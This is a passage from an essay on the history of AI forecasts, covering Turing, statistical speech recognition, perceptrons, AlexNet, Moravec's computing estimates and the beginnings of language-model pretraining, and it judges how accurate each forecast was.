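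He then estimated how long it would take to write that much program by hand. He produced about a thousand digits a day, so 10^9 digits would take him a million working days. Sixty people, each working about 333 days a year, could do it in fifty years "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

Turing's argument applied only to very large programs. He thought that 10^7 digits of storage was already practicable, and the same sixty people could have filled that in under six months. His argument is a good example of what Constant called a presumptive anomaly, because programming by hand worked well in 1950, but Turing had a quantitative reason to expect it to fail on a more ambitious task.

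### The child machine

Turing proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the initial program would be short. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

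Turing proposed teaching a machine partly through rewards and punishments. The machine would become less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment, and more likely to repeat what led to a reward. This is close to modern reinforcement learning. He had tried it on one machine and taught the machine "a few things", though he did not consider the experiment a real success.

He also saw why rewards would not be enough. If a teacher can communicate only by reward or punishment, each signal carries at most one binary digit of information. Turing's example was a child learning the poem "Casabianca" by a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. The poem has forty lines, so at up to five yes-or-no questions a letter, the child would need several thousand questions and would, Turing wrote, "feel very sore indeed". Conveying 10^9 binary digits to a machine at one signal a second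 would take almost 32 years without a break.

Turing concluded that the machine also needed "unemotional" channels of communication. A teacher could use rewards to train it to obey orders in some symbolic language, then use that language to teach it everything else. He also considered building in a complete system of logic so the machine could draw conclusions from what it was told.

### The forecast for the year 2000

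In the same paper Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Copeland notes that some commentators have reversed this and had Turing predict that computers would fool people 70% of the time, rather than at least 30%.

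Computers were still far from that when the fifty years were up. At a contest at Dartmouth College in January 2000, judges mistook a human for a computer ten times but never a computer for a human. The judges spoke to one contestant at a time, which Copeland thinks makes people too suspicious, but a fairer format would hardly have closed so large a gap.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) came much closer to the game as Turing described it. Each participant held five-minute conversations with a person and a computer system at the same time, then decided which was the person. Jones and Bergen registered their plan in advance and ran the experiment on two separate groups of people. They told two language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1, to adopt a humanlike persona. As baselines, they also tested the language model GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s program that uses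 hand-written rules to turn a user's statements into questions.

| System | Interrogators who took it for the human | Interrogators who were right | Within Turing's 70% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 27% | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1 | 56% | 44% | Yes |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | No |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% | No |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real human, a far better result than Turing had predicted. ELIZA missed his limit by only seven percentage points, so the limit was not very demanding, and some system may well have met it before 2025. Turing's date was therefore wrong by at most about 25 years.

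Turing made a more cautious forecast in the 1952 radio discussion. When Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, Turing answered, "at least 100 years". If five minutes with an ordinary interrogator is a hard enough test, he was too pessimistic by at least 27 years.

### How much Turing got right

As Turing expected, the systems that met his forecast learned most of what they could do instead of being programmed by hand. He was less definite about which kind of learning would succeed. Muggleton (2012), in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, finds three routes to AI in Turing's 1950 paper: programming by hand, learning almost from scratch, and learning on top of built-in logic and background knowledge. Muggleton reads the paper as a fifty-year plan for the third, an approach he helped to found. But Turing wrote only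 that "opinions may vary" about how much to build in, and most of the field eventually built in much less than Muggleton's approach does.

Turing's record on mechanism is mixed. He was right that rewards carry too little information for a machine to learn from them alone, and right to include randomness in the search for good behaviour. But he pictured a teacher giving the machine roughly as much attention as a child gets, and did not suggest training it on huge collections of existing text or recordings. He also thought computers probably didn't need to be any faster. His estimate of the storage needed was low, at least compared with the machines that passed his test. The version of LLaMa-3.1 that Jones and Bergen tested has 405 billion weights. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing estimated, although a smaller model might also have passed.

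Turing never predicted when most researchers would turn to machine learning. His fifty-year prediction was about success at the imitation game. A convincing demonstration was published 12 years after his 1947 lecture, and adoption began 41 years after it.

Turing's most accurate predictions were about the consequences of machine learning. He wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", which fairly describes how little engineers understand trained neural networks. He also expected such machines to make mistakes, because nothing learned from experience is completely certain.

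### Samuel's checkers program

The convincing demonstration of machine learning was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel of IBM described in 1959. It chose its moves by looking several moves ahead and scoring the positions it could reach. The score was a weighted sum of features, such as how many pieces each side had and how freely they could move. Samuel supplied the features, and the program found the weights as it played. It compared its score for the current position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer together. After eight to ten hours of play, it could beat Samuel.

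Samuel's program was a counterexample to Lovelace's objection that a machine cannot originate anything. It also avoided the limit in Newman's example, because weights learned in one game helped in positions the program had never seen. According to Koch and Peterson, Samuel's work became the basis for reinforcement learning.

Samuel also wrote that programming computers to learn from experience should eventually remove the need for much detailed programming. He gave no date for this forecast, but it described the shift to machine learning 29 years before speech researchers began to adopt it. His checkers program was weak evidence for so broad a claim. Checkers has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can generate as many practice games as it has time to play. Nobody could produce English sentences or medical cases that way.

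### Getting the rules out of experts

The builders of expert systems ran into the problem that Turing had calculated. They spent years interviewing experts and had to enter every relationship between facts separately, including those too obvious for an expert to mention. Koch and Peterson retell the story of a medical program that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the fact that men cannot have such diseases.

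Douglas Lenat's CYC project tried to solve this by entering common sense by hand. Given that Garcia is finishing a marathon, CYC could conclude that Garcia is wet, because it had rules linking marathons to exertion, exertion to sweat, and sweat to being wet. But people had to write each rule, and everyday life requires a vast number of them.

Language presented the same difficulty. Haigh remembers two sentences from his student days, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". A reader needs to know that there are fruit flies but no time flies in order to see that "flies" is a verb in the first and part of a noun in the second. Most researchers took such examples to mean that programs needed more knowledge. The computational linguist Yorick Wilks observed in 1977 that almost all AI language programs shared a "strong emphasis on the role of knowledge".

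### Jelinek's group at IBM

IBM took up speech recognition in the 1970s because it wanted new uses for its mainframes. Fred Jelinek, who led the work, joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. He did not try to write down the rules of English.

His group used a hidden Markov model, which treats the words someone says as a hidden sequence that produces the sounds a microphone records. For a recording A, the program looks for the sequence of words W that maximises

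P(A | W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability of hearing those sounds if the speaker said those words. The second, P(W), is the probability that anyone would say those words. In the simplest version, the program estimates P(W) by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the word before it. It gets those probabilities by counting, without using a grammar. If "want" appears 1,000 times in the training text, followed 600 times by "to" and three times by "two", the program assigns "to" 200 times the probability of "two" after "want", even though they sound the same.

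A statistical model of word pairs needs a great deal of text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 25 million different pairs, and most of them are rare. Before the web, that much machine-readable text was hard to find. IBM got its largest source by accident, when it transcribed 100 million words of legal documents while defending itself against antitrust cases. That was an average of about four words for every possible pair.

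By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. Later in the decade the group applied similar statistical methods to translation. Wilks called the approach "big data, small program".

### The speech contests of 1987 and 1988

IBM's results did not immediately persuade other researchers. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had written in a scathing letter that speech recognition attracted funders much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. According to Koch and Peterson, his criticism largely ended funding for computational linguistics in the United States until 1986, apart from one attempt in the early 1970s.

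When DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, returned to speech recognition, it wanted a way to see what it was paying for. In 1985 one of its managers, Allen Sears, proposed a competition, an approach later known as benchmarking, in which teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The most accurate system would win the grant, and every team would have to explain its methods.

The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model. BBN won narrowly, which surprised everyone involved. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical model won easily. Such models had existed since the 1960s, but John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had derided them as "dumb engineering".

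Benchmarks soon spread to information retrieval and vision. A higher score was enough to justify a method, so researchers no longer had to convince rivals that it was a good theory of language or thought. Koch and Peterson also counted papers on different methods at 14 leading conferences, but their data begin in 1993, too late to show when the first change happened. By then, most of the methods gaining or losing popularity were kinds of machine learning.

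Cristianini (2014) reached a compatible explanation by applying Kuhn's ideas to the contents of the longest-running series of AI conferences. On this account, a field changes its paradigm when it replaces its exemplars, and AI's new exemplars were speech recognition and translation. Cristianini's *Shortcuts to artificial intelligence* (AIhub, 2020) attributes their success to large amounts of data that people had already created for other purposes, which was true of IBM's legal documents.

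### Who still expected it between 1960 and 1985?

Several groups kept working on machine learning during these years, though few belonged to mainstream AI. Many pattern recognition researchers worked in engineering schools and considered theirs a separate field. Even IBM did not think of Jelinek's work as AI. In 1968 Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers published a program called Boxes, which learned by trial and error to balance a pole on a moving cart. Muggleton counts it among the descendants of Turing's child machine. By 1980 Ryszard Michalski, Tom Mitchell and Jaime Carbonell were organising machine learning as a research field of its own.

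The work of these builders shows that they thought learning was possible and worth pursuing, but not that they expected most of their colleagues to give up writing rules. None of them is known for a forecast of when that would happen. Critics came closer to predicting the end of written rules than to predicting what would replace them. By 1984 Marvin Minsky and the language researcher Roger Schank were warning publicly that expert systems contained little real intelligence, but neither was recommending statistics. The surprise at the 1987 result suggests that even speech specialists did not expect the change.

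### Why it took forty years

Part of the delay was unavoidable. People who rejected statistical speech recognition in 1965 were right that it did not yet work. A method that took a mainframe all night to process one sentence in 1984 would have been hopeless on the computers of the 1960s, and there was very little text or recorded speech to train it on. Makhoul gave both reasons for the long neglect of hidden Markov models.

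The way the United States funded AI probably added to the delay. From 1963 DARPA, then called ARPA, gave a few leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon millions of dollars a year with few conditions, under a policy to "fund people, not projects". Those researchers mostly believed in manipulating symbols by rule, and they helped plan the agency's programme. There was no common test, so an outsider with a cruder but more accurate method had no good way to prove that it was more accurate.

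Koch and Peterson give benchmarking most of the credit for ending this wait. That seems right for the spread of machine learning but not for its invention, since IBM had a working system before DARPA held its first contest. Contests probably would not have helped much in 1970 either, because a statistical entry would have had too little data and too slow a computer. But by the early 1980s the method worked, and most of the field still ignored it. Benchmarks may have saved a few of the forty years. The rest of the wait was for faster computers and more data, which Turing had not expected to matter so much.

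## Deep learning, 1958 to 2012

By the 1990s most speech and language researchers let programs learn from data, but people still chose what the programs measured. A neural network with enough layers can also learn what to measure. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, forecast in 1958 that neural networks would read handwriting and obey spoken commands. They now do both, but for much of the intervening period few researchers thought networks were the right approach.

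For scoring, the shift to deep learning means the move from features designed by people to features learned by networks of many layers. Bell Labs' check-reading system already learned its features in the 1990s, so a strict grader could date the first demonstration to then, but that system read only handwritten characters. In 2012 a network beat the best hand-designed systems by a wide margin at recognising objects in ordinary photographs, and the lead times below are measured to that year.

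Adoption of deep learning was very fast. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* shows that only one or two entries to the main image recognition contest used it in 2012, and almost all did the next year. Machine translation followed by about 2016, so 2013 to 2016 is a reasonable range for adoption.

### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Rosenblatt (1958) called his machine the perceptron. In its simplest form, light-sensitive points send signals through random connections to a few hundred units. Half of the units count toward one answer, such as "square", and half toward another, such as "circle". The machine gives the answer whose units produce the stronger total signal. A unit gains strength whenever it is active, and units on the winning side gain it faster. If a trainer forces the right answer for enough squares and circles, the machine starts to give the right answer by itself.

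Rosenblatt calculated that a perceptron with 100 units on each side and 100 examples of each shape would be right 92% of the time about a shape it had seen and 85% of the time about a new one. Adding units would bring both figures closer to 100%. Simulations on an IBM computer matched his main predictions.

He then forecast that perceptrons could, in principle, read print and handwriting and respond to spoken commands. At the next stage, they might translate speech in one language into speech or writing in another. They might also search a library and write abstracts of what they found. Neural networks eventually did all of this, in roughly the order he listed.

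Rosenblatt's text was more careful than the press coverage. The New York Times, as quoted by The Open University, reported that the Navy expected a machine able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt wrote that nobody could yet evaluate such speculation. He wanted the cost of a unit to fall to a few hundredths of its level at the time, and he expected no practical applications soon. He mentioned "two years or ten years", but only for the next stage of research.

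Rosenblatt deserves credit for foreseeing, 54 years ahead, that deep learning was possible and what its consequences would be. He was less accurate about how it would work. His simple perceptron adjusted only one layer, and he thought it might need an attached conventional computer to handle grammar, which later networks learned from examples.

### Minsky and Papert's intuition

Soon perhaps as many as a hundred groups were experimenting with perceptrons, according to a passage quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022). Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT set out to establish what the machines could not do and published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

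The best-known limit concerns exclusive-or, a rule whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit multiplies its inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. To follow the rule, it needs

w₁ > t, w₂ > t, w₁ + w₂ ≤ t and 0 ≤ t

Adding w₁ > t to w₂ > t gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t ≥ t, which contradicts w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so no choice of weights can work.

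A second layer of units removes the problem, but in the 1960s nobody knew how to train one efficiently. Minsky and Papert considered networks with more layers and reported "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. That ranking is hard to establish, but the forecast clearly failed. Iklé was right that a proof of impossibility makes a good forecast, and the proof about single units still holds. Minsky and Papert had no proof for their claim about deeper networks.

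The book probably gets too much blame for what followed. By the mid-1960s researchers already knew its main arguments, and one of the largest groups, at the Stanford Research Institute, had moved to rule-based robotics. A researcher quoted in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* says the main reason was that there was no way to train networks with several layers. According to *Investigating AI's Challenges in Reasoning and Explanation from a Historical Perspective* (2023), Papert himself later conceded that the turn away from networks had been largely a mistake, because nearly half of the book's findings supported networks.

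### Backpropagation and the second retreat

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a training method that others had discovered earlier. The program compares the network's output with the right answer and calculates whether a small increase in each weight in the last layer would reduce the error. It then uses the chain rule from calculus to do the same for each earlier layer, back to the first. Finally, it changes every weight slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next example.

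Yann LeCun, who had worked with Hinton, used backpropagation at Bell Labs to train networks that read checks. At one point his system read more than 10% of all checks deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. It worked much less well on larger, more complex images. By 2008 many researchers had moved to support vector machines, which separate two kinds of example with the widest possible margin and have a tidier mathematical theory.

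*Deep Learning in Science* (2020) attributes this retreat to hardware that made deep networks impractical. Many researchers at the time concluded instead that learning a deep network from random starting weights was too difficult, as Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017). The networks had in fact needed far more labelled data and computation.

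### The 2012 contest

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Princeton and later Stanford, supplied the data with ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs that people had sorted into nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010 she ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each photograph and scored if any was right.

Support vector machines won the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011, with little improvement between the two years. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won with a neural network, now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, about ten percentage points lower than the 2011 winner's. The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%.

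AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors at every position in an image. LeCun had developed this type of network about twenty years earlier. The largest difference between AlexNet and his 1998 network was size. The 1998 network had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. AlexNet's builders also replaced the usual formula for a unit's output with one that returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. In one test, this made a smaller network learn six times as fast. They enlarged the training set 2,048-fold by cropping and mirroring the photographs.

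The network trained for five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games and do many calculations at once. Understanding AI reports that these were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Even on a processor only a hundred times slower, training would have taken 500 to 600 days.

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in their report of the result that their experiments suggested they could improve it "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". This forecast was correct, but it was much easier to make after the contest than before.

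### How people received the parts

Few people expected much from ImageNet. A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had "taken this idea way too far". When she presented the collection at the main computer vision conference in 2009, the organisers put it in a poster session. Eleven teams entered the first contest and fewer entered the second. Li herself began to wonder whether the project had failed. She remembers that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

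CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its graphics chips, did no better at first. Nvidia announced it in late 2006, and investors disliked the cost. By the end of 2008 the company's share price had fallen by 70%, though most share prices fell that year. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

Vision researchers rejected the method as well as the data. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that the leading vision conference turned down a paper by LeCun and others around the time of Krizhevsky's own success. The conference rejected it because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most of the field assumed that training a network on labelled pictures would never be enough to solve object recognition.

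Even the people who supplied the data and hardware for deep learning did not foresee it. Li was right that vision programs needed far more data, but she was hardly thinking about neural networks when she built ImageNet. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was right that graphics chips could do more than graphics, but the uses he had in mind for CUDA were weather simulation and oil exploration.

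### A warning from speech recognition

The one good warning came in 2009, when Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech and the quality of the results surprised him. He presented them at a conference that year. By his own account, he then wrote to Nvidia that he had "just told a thousand machine-learning researchers" to buy its cards and asked for a free one, but the company refused.

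Anyone in that audience had three years' notice that networks trained on graphics chips could do much better than expected. The teams that entered the ImageNet contest in 2010 and 2011 did not act on it, and Hinton's own team was the first to submit a deep network. The earlier teams may have thought speech was a different problem. It was reasonable at the time to doubt that one result in speech would carry over to photographs, but the result was strong enough to justify trying.

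### Moravec's arithmetic

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most detailed early forecast that bears on the shift. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It seems to detect about a million edges and movements, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

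1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

He argued that nobody would tie up a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person, so researchers would have to wait until a machine of that power cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. Growth slower than the fastest he had seen would still have met that date. A research program in 1998 typically had 500 MIPS, and reaching 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings. That would have taken until 2016 at one doubling a year, or until 2024 at one every 18 months.

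Moravec's hardware forecast of 100 trillion instructions a second was about right. In the early 2020s, a graphics card costing around $1,000 could do tens of trillions of arithmetic operations a second, or more than 100 trillion at the low precision that is enough for neural networks. Instructions and arithmetic operations are not quite the same unit, but the error is small for a forecast made more than twenty years ahead.

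His estimate for the brain is much less certain. In a published comment on the article, Anders Sandberg counted signals between groups of brain cells instead and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times as much. But if computers double in power every year, that difference delays the date by less than seven years.

Moravec had published similar dates ten years earlier, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He put the brain at 10 trillion operations a second and wrote that, if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would match it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Japan's Earth Simulator, a much more expensive machine, passed that level in 2002, at about 36 trillion operations a second. By the later publication, Moravec had raised his estimate for the brain tenfold, but his date for cheap machines was no later because computers had improved faster than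 he had assumed.

### What Moravec foresaw about learning

Moravec also gave a reason why learning would replace hand-crafting. He wrote that on a 1 MIPS computer, the best vision programs were finely crafted by hand because there was no computing power to waste. At 100 MIPS, a program could evaluate many hypotheses using many adjustable numbers, and learning programs set those numbers better than "the overburdened programmers". He expected learning of all sorts to become more important as computers grew more powerful.

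His best evidence was the history of programs that read printed text. In the late 1980s, these programs ran on 10-MIPS computers and used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the newest ones learned to recognize letters entirely from data. Speech recognition had followed a similar course.

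He also correctly predicted the economics of learned programs. He expected large computers "at the factory" to process huge training sets and companies to copy the results into many cheaper machines, which is how companies now train and distribute neural networks.

But he did not forecast deep learning. He wrote in reply to Sandberg that ways of organising control and learning that were "more situation-specialized than neural nets" seemed much better for robots. He also cited graphics hardware as an example of specialised chips that had been useful outside AI, but thought their advantage might be fleeting. Fourteen years later, AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards. Together they could do at most about 3 trillion operations a second, only 3% of what he thought a brain required, so no one could have used his estimate to date the shift either.

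Moravec hoped that a commercial robot industry would soon pay for better AI. Instead, video game players paid for the chips, and people who posted photographs on the web provided most of the data.

### Hanson's objections

Moravec attributed AI's slow progress between 1960 and 1990 to a lack of computing power. Computers had become 100,000 times as powerful, but AI groups had bought cheaper machines and shared them among more people, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS.

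Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether, if progress depended on the computing power available to a typical researcher, funders could speed it up by firing nearly everyone and giving supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each and computing power doubles every year, so each has 100 million MIPS after 20 years. Ten researchers who each started with a hundred times as much power would reach that level in about 14 years. But he doubted that ten people could make enough discoveries in that time, since many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

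Hanson also pointed out that Moravec's examples all came from areas such as vision and speech. Many AI researchers had avoided these areas because they needed so much computing power, and had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, which faster computers might not help with. Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to skim off the conscious surface of thought, and that most intelligence is unconscious and needs both computing power and a vast amount of knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster machines would also supply the knowledge, Moravec accepted that larger systems would require gathering much more data.

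Hanson had found a gap in the argument, because faster processors alone would not have produced ImageNet. Li and her student calculated that collecting it with student labour would take more than 18 years. They finished in two because Amazon had launched a service that let them hire people all over the world to label pictures.

### The builders' record

Hinton and LeCun kept working on neural networks when few others did, but that alone does not count as a forecast. Hinton described a training method in 1986 and LeCun described a working design in 1998, so both deserve credit for showing what was possible and for working out much of the mechanism. Hinton's 2009 advice to buy graphics cards came closer to a forecast, and it was right about the hardware.

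Yoshua Bengio and LeCun made a more general argument in 2007. They called support vector machines and similar methods shallow because these methods match an input against stored templates and then add up the results. For complicated tasks, they argued, a shallow method may need an enormous number of templates and examples where a deep network needs far fewer. This was another of Constant's presumptive anomalies, because support vector machines were still working well. Bengio and LeCun were right about the move to deep networks, and about part of the reason for it, five years before AlexNet.

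Jürgen Schmidhuber's foresight is harder to grade. Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, names him with Moravec among the few who predicted how the field would develop, but cites no particular text. Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland trained large networks on graphics chips in 2010 and 2011, and Krizhevsky and colleagues acknowledge that AlexNet's design resembles one of these networks. The laboratory gets credit for an early demonstration, at most two years before AlexNet.

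Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote in 2009 that 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI. He predicted an achievement without giving a method, so his forecast is not graded here.

| Text or statement | What it got right | Years to 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt, 1958 | Possibility, consequences | 54 |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Limits of one layer, but wrong about more layers | 43 |
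| Moravec, 1998 | Direction (learning), hardware, some consequences | 14 |
| LeCun's network, 1998 | Possibility, most of the mechanism | 14 |
| Bengio and LeCun, 2007 | Direction, part of the mechanism | 5 |
| Hinton's advice, 2009 | Hardware | 3 |

None of them gave a date for the shift.

### Go

Forecasts for the board game Go show that people could underestimate deep learning even after 2012. Go has far more possible moves than chess. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat the best human Go players. By 2014 the best programs chose a move by playing out many random games from the current position. Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest, guessed that year that it would take another ten years.

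DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined deep networks with a search through possible moves, beat a professional in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Coulom's guess was about eight years too long. Gwern recalls that just before AlphaGo, people usually expected a program to beat a professional within a few years and the world champion in "a decade or two". This recollection dates from after the event, but it fits Coulom's guess. People who extrapolated from existing programs had no reason to expect such a sudden jump, because it came from a change of method.

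### Was the surprise unavoidable?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern drafted this account for a 2019 newsletter, trying to explain why nearly everyone, Gwern included, had ignored neural networks. The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A general method has to learn almost everything from data. While computers are slow and data is scarce, a researcher gets better results by building human knowledge into a program.
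2. Programs with built-in knowledge may improve less as computers get faster, but nobody can see this until someone runs both kinds at a large scale.
3. Researchers and funders therefore prefer the programs with built-in knowledge. The general method gets little work, which makes it look even less promising.
4. To make the general method succeed, people have to find the right techniques by trial and error. Each trial would need a supercomputer, and nobody will pay for one without good results.
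5. An appeal to future computers sounds like wishful thinking, and supporters of the method have no way to prove otherwise.

The field stays in this trap until computers are so cheap that people with almost no funding can afford the failures. Then the method seems to succeed overnight. Gwern concludes that introducing the ideas earlier would not have made much difference, even backpropagation in the 1950s.

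Much of the history fits this account. LeCun's small networks did badly on large images, support vector machines won the first two ImageNet contests, and the breakthrough came on two gaming graphics cards. According to a comment on *the perceptron controversy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, early computers reused one small circuit for every calculation, whereas hardware built for neural networks twenty years earlier would probably have needed an unaffordable area of silicon.

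There was some evidence in the 1990s of which methods would improve with scale. Gwern asks what graph a sceptic at the time should have believed, and Moravec described something close to one in 1998. He showed that learned programs overtook hand-built ones at reading text as computers went from 10 to 100 MIPS. His comparison concerned learning in general, but check-reading neural networks were already in commercial use, so a reader could have inferred that neural networks would also improve with faster computers. The delay also lasted a little longer than it had to. CUDA, ImageNet and Hinton's speech results were all available by the end of 2009, so up to three years of it had nothing to do with the price of computers.

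A more serious difficulty is that supporters of any failing method can also say it will win once computers are fast enough, and most of them will be wrong. Gwern's account explains why a good general method would look bad for decades, but not how people at the time could distinguish it from a bad one.

### Were the sceptics right at the time?

One reader of the Understanding AI article replied that the conventional wisdom had been correct, because neural networks, large collections of pictures and graphics chips achieved little separately and worked only in combination. The reader cited the economist Brian Arthur, who argues that new technologies are combinations of older ones.

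This reply is a fair defence of someone who said in 2008 that neural networks could not recognise objects in photographs, but not of someone who assumed they never would. The speech results also count against it, because by 2009 networks and graphics chips were working well together without ImageNet. Still, it explains why so few people saw the shift coming, because a forecaster had to follow three separate lines of work, and the people leading two of them were not thinking about neural networks.

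### Can computing power date a shift?

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, criticises forecasts that start from the brain's computing power. In his account, the arrival date of human-level AI depends on three things: the computing power available, knowledge of how to build AI, and the computing power needed at a given level of knowledge. Only the first follows a steady trend, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the other two cannot give a date, however good the graph of computing power is.

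The essay is a dialogue with an imaginary Moravec, who predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Readers objected that the real Moravec had predicted only that a supercomputer would be powerful enough by then. A heading in his 1988 book reads "human equivalence in 40 years", or by 2028. The essay's criticism applies to that date too, if he meant intelligent machines and not just the hardware. It does not weaken his forecast about hardware or his claim that learning would spread as computers improved.

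In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman defended forecasts based on computing power. He argued that computing power deserves the most attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the amount of human work on AI had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, asked whether support vector machines could match modern image recognition with any amount of computing power, given the same training data. Mark Xu accommodated both views by suggesting that each method improves with more computing power up to some limit, and that better methods mostly raise the limit.

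If Xu is right, a forecaster in 1998 could have inferred from the growth of computing power that researchers would need a method with a higher limit. To predict deep learning, the forecaster would also have needed to know that neural networks had a higher limit, and the networks of 1998 were far too small for anyone to tell.

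## Pretraining, 1951 to 2020

AlexNet learned its own features, but people had to label more than a million photographs to train it, and it could only sort pictures into the contest's 1,000 categories. Most systems of the time were just as narrow. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a model that learns to predict pneumonia from one hospital's cases and may not work at a nearby hospital. Between 2018 and 2020, language researchers got around both problems by pretraining models on ordinary text, which needs no labels and lets one model serve many tasks.

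### Learning from the next word

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which might have 50,000 entries. The training program then uses backpropagation to change the weights slightly, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. Because the text contains the right answers, a passage of a thousand tokens provides about a thousand training examples without anyone having to label them.

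The loss measures how badly the network predicted. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 10% after "I", then gives "like" 25% and "chocolate" 2%. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

(−ln 0.10 − ln 0.25 − ln 0.02) / 3 = (2.30 + 1.39 + 3.91) / 3 ≈ 2.53

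Researchers also call this number the cross-entropy or log-perplexity. The perplexity is e^2.53, or about 12.6, which means the model's predictions were as uncertain as an even choice among 12.6 tokens. A model that gave all 50,000 tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.8.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the same number measures how far a model can compress text. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Anyone who has the same model can turn the bits back into text. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to make text files as small as possible.

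Most of these models are transformers, a kind of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer calculates how strongly each token in a passage bears on the others. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was wet", for example, "it" refers to the road, but if the last word were "tired", "it" would refer to the chicken. A model that identifies the right one will better predict the text that follows. Transformers also process all the positions in a passage at once during training, which suits graphics chips.

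### One model, many tasks

In January 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder described ULMFiT, a network they first trained to predict the text of Wikipedia articles. They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it a little more on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. With 100 labelled examples, ULMFiT could match a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. OpenAI's GPT, a transformer trained on about 7,000 unpublished books, followed in June. In October Google released BERT, which learned by filling in missing words from the text on both sides.

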